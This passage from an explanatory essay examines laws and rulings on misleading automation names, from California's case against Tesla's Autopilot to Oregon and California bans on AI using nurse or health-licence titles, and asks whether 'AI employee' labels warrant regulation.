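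The department had to show that Tesla's marketing was misleading, not that the name had made anyone drive less carefully. Tesla objected that "not one single customer" had come forward to complain, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was misled, because a driver who wrongly thinks the car needs no watching may discover the mistake only in a crash. The ruling is a poor guide to what would happen to a company that used an ambiguous name but described its product accurately, because Tesla's "no action required" claim was plainly false.

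Carscoops reports that Tesla responded by discontinuing the Autopilot feature altogether in the United States and Canada. That makes it hard to find out whether drivers paid more attention after the name disappeared, because any change in how people drive new Teslas could come from the different software.

Buyers have had less success than the regulator. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit decertified a class action by customers who said Tesla had deceived them about full self-driving. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, there was no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware.

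### Titles that imply a licence

An Oregon bill that became law on 24 June 2025 forbids a "nonhuman entity", including "an agent powered by artificial intelligence", from using nursing titles. The bill, by Travis Nelson, a state representative and registered nurse, responded to AI products whose makers advertised them as doing much of a nurse's work, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Ensuring that AI tools aren’t called ‘nurse’*. The original version covered "nurse" and "other similar titles", but the Oregon Legislature (2025) replaced this with a list of specific titles and abbreviations, such as Advanced Practice Registered Nurse and APRN.

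The wording is odd because it addresses the ban to the software, and an AI agent can't obey a law or pay a fine. A court could apply the ban to the vendor, since a company is also a nonhuman entity, but naming the people who develop and sell the product would have been simpler.

California's governor signed AB 489 on 11 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. State law already prohibited people and companies from using words or letters that falsely implied a health-care licence. The bill extends this prohibition to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). The rule therefore applies if a company's chatbot introduces itself as a doctor, even if its adverts never use the word.

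The boards that license health professionals are responsible for enforcement. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists preparations such as a newsletter notice and, if necessary, a new enforcement code. How actively the boards will pursue AI companies is still unclear.

Patients have good reason to rely on a professional title. In Oregon, a nurse must hold a licence or certificate from the state nursing board (Nieubuurt, 2025, *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary*). A patient who hears "nurse" can assume that the speaker has trained, has met the board's standards and could lose the right to practise after a serious mistake. Suppose a caller to a hospital's phone line is told to double a dose of painkillers. If she thinks the advice came from a nurse, she may take the tablets without checking the packet. If the speaker is software, nobody has a nursing licence at stake,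 although the hospital may still be liable.

This reasoning is persuasive, but it is not evidence that patients check advice less when software has a nurse's title. Researchers could test this by giving people the same advice, with planted errors, under the names "AI nurse" and "AI health assistant", and counting how many notice the errors under each name.

The laws are also meant to protect jobs. The sponsors of AB 489 were the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, and SEIU California, a union whose members include health workers. Supporters of a similar bill in Washington State cited both patient safety and worker protections, according to the Washington Legislature's *House Bill Report*. The two aims overlap because a hospital may find it easier to replace nurses with software that is called a nurse. But a title law doesn't stop a hospital from giving nurses' work to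 software with a different name.

### Objections to regulating names

Tesla argued that the First Amendment protected its advertising and that the department had ignored its warnings to drivers. American courts give advertising less protection than other speech, and none if it is misleading, so the free speech argument depends largely on whether the name misleads people. Oregon's ban may be easier to challenge than the Tesla ruling, because it applies even if a company makes clear that its "AI registered nurse" is software. But with a flat ban, regulators don't need a long hearing about what each advert implied.

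The AAA Foundation's experiment partly answers the argument about warnings. The AutonoDrive drivers had correct information about the system's limits and still overestimated it. Afterwards, 42% of them said the name made the system sound more capable than it was. People may therefore be misled by a name even when they recognise that it exaggerates, although the pictures and the enthusiastic training could also explain the drivers' overconfidence.

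A more practical objection is that changing a name doesn't change the product. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars after the federal road safety agency decided that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse by drivers. The remedy was a software update, and in December 2025 the agency was still investigating whether it worked. Super Cruise uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead, sounds an alarm if not, and eventually stops the car. These safeguards work even if the driver has never thought about the name. Requiring driver monitoring would probably improve safety more than requiring a better name. But banning a misleading name costs little, and it can change what people expect of the car before they buy it.

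Experience with a system may also soon matter more than its name. Before the AAA Foundation's drive, the two groups differed significantly on all eight collision scenarios, but afterward they did so on only three. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers became more confident, not because the AutonoDrive drivers became more realistic. Almost nothing had happened on the road to justify the increase. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

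Experience seems to correct people when it includes a failure. Russell and colleagues staged an emergency halfway through their test-track session, such as the car drifting out of its lane. Afterwards, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more. Learning this way is dangerous outside a test track. It may also be slow in an office, where a manager could approve hundreds of invoices without finding out that one was wrong.

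### "AI employee" and "digital worker"

No government appears to have restricted the terms "AI employee" or "digital worker". Laws that protect professional titles would be hard to extend to these terms, because employees don't need a licence and the word "employee" doesn't imply any particular training. Those laws would fit "AI lawyer" better, since lawyers need a licence.

The Tesla case is a closer precedent for vendors. If a company advertised an invoice agent as an employee that needed no supervision, but it regularly approved bad invoices, a regulator could treat the claim as false advertising under existing law. The main problem would be the promise about supervision, as it was on Tesla's website, and the word "employee" would be supporting evidence at most.

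A firm that calls its own software an employee is in a different position, because it is not selling anything to the managers who check the work. The name may make them less careful, but the firm suffers much of the harm from their mistakes and can change the name whenever it likes. The case for a law would be stronger where outsiders are harmed, as when a bank's "digital employee" emails a customer who takes it for a person. Even then, requiring the email to identify its sender as software would address the confusion more directly than banning the job title.
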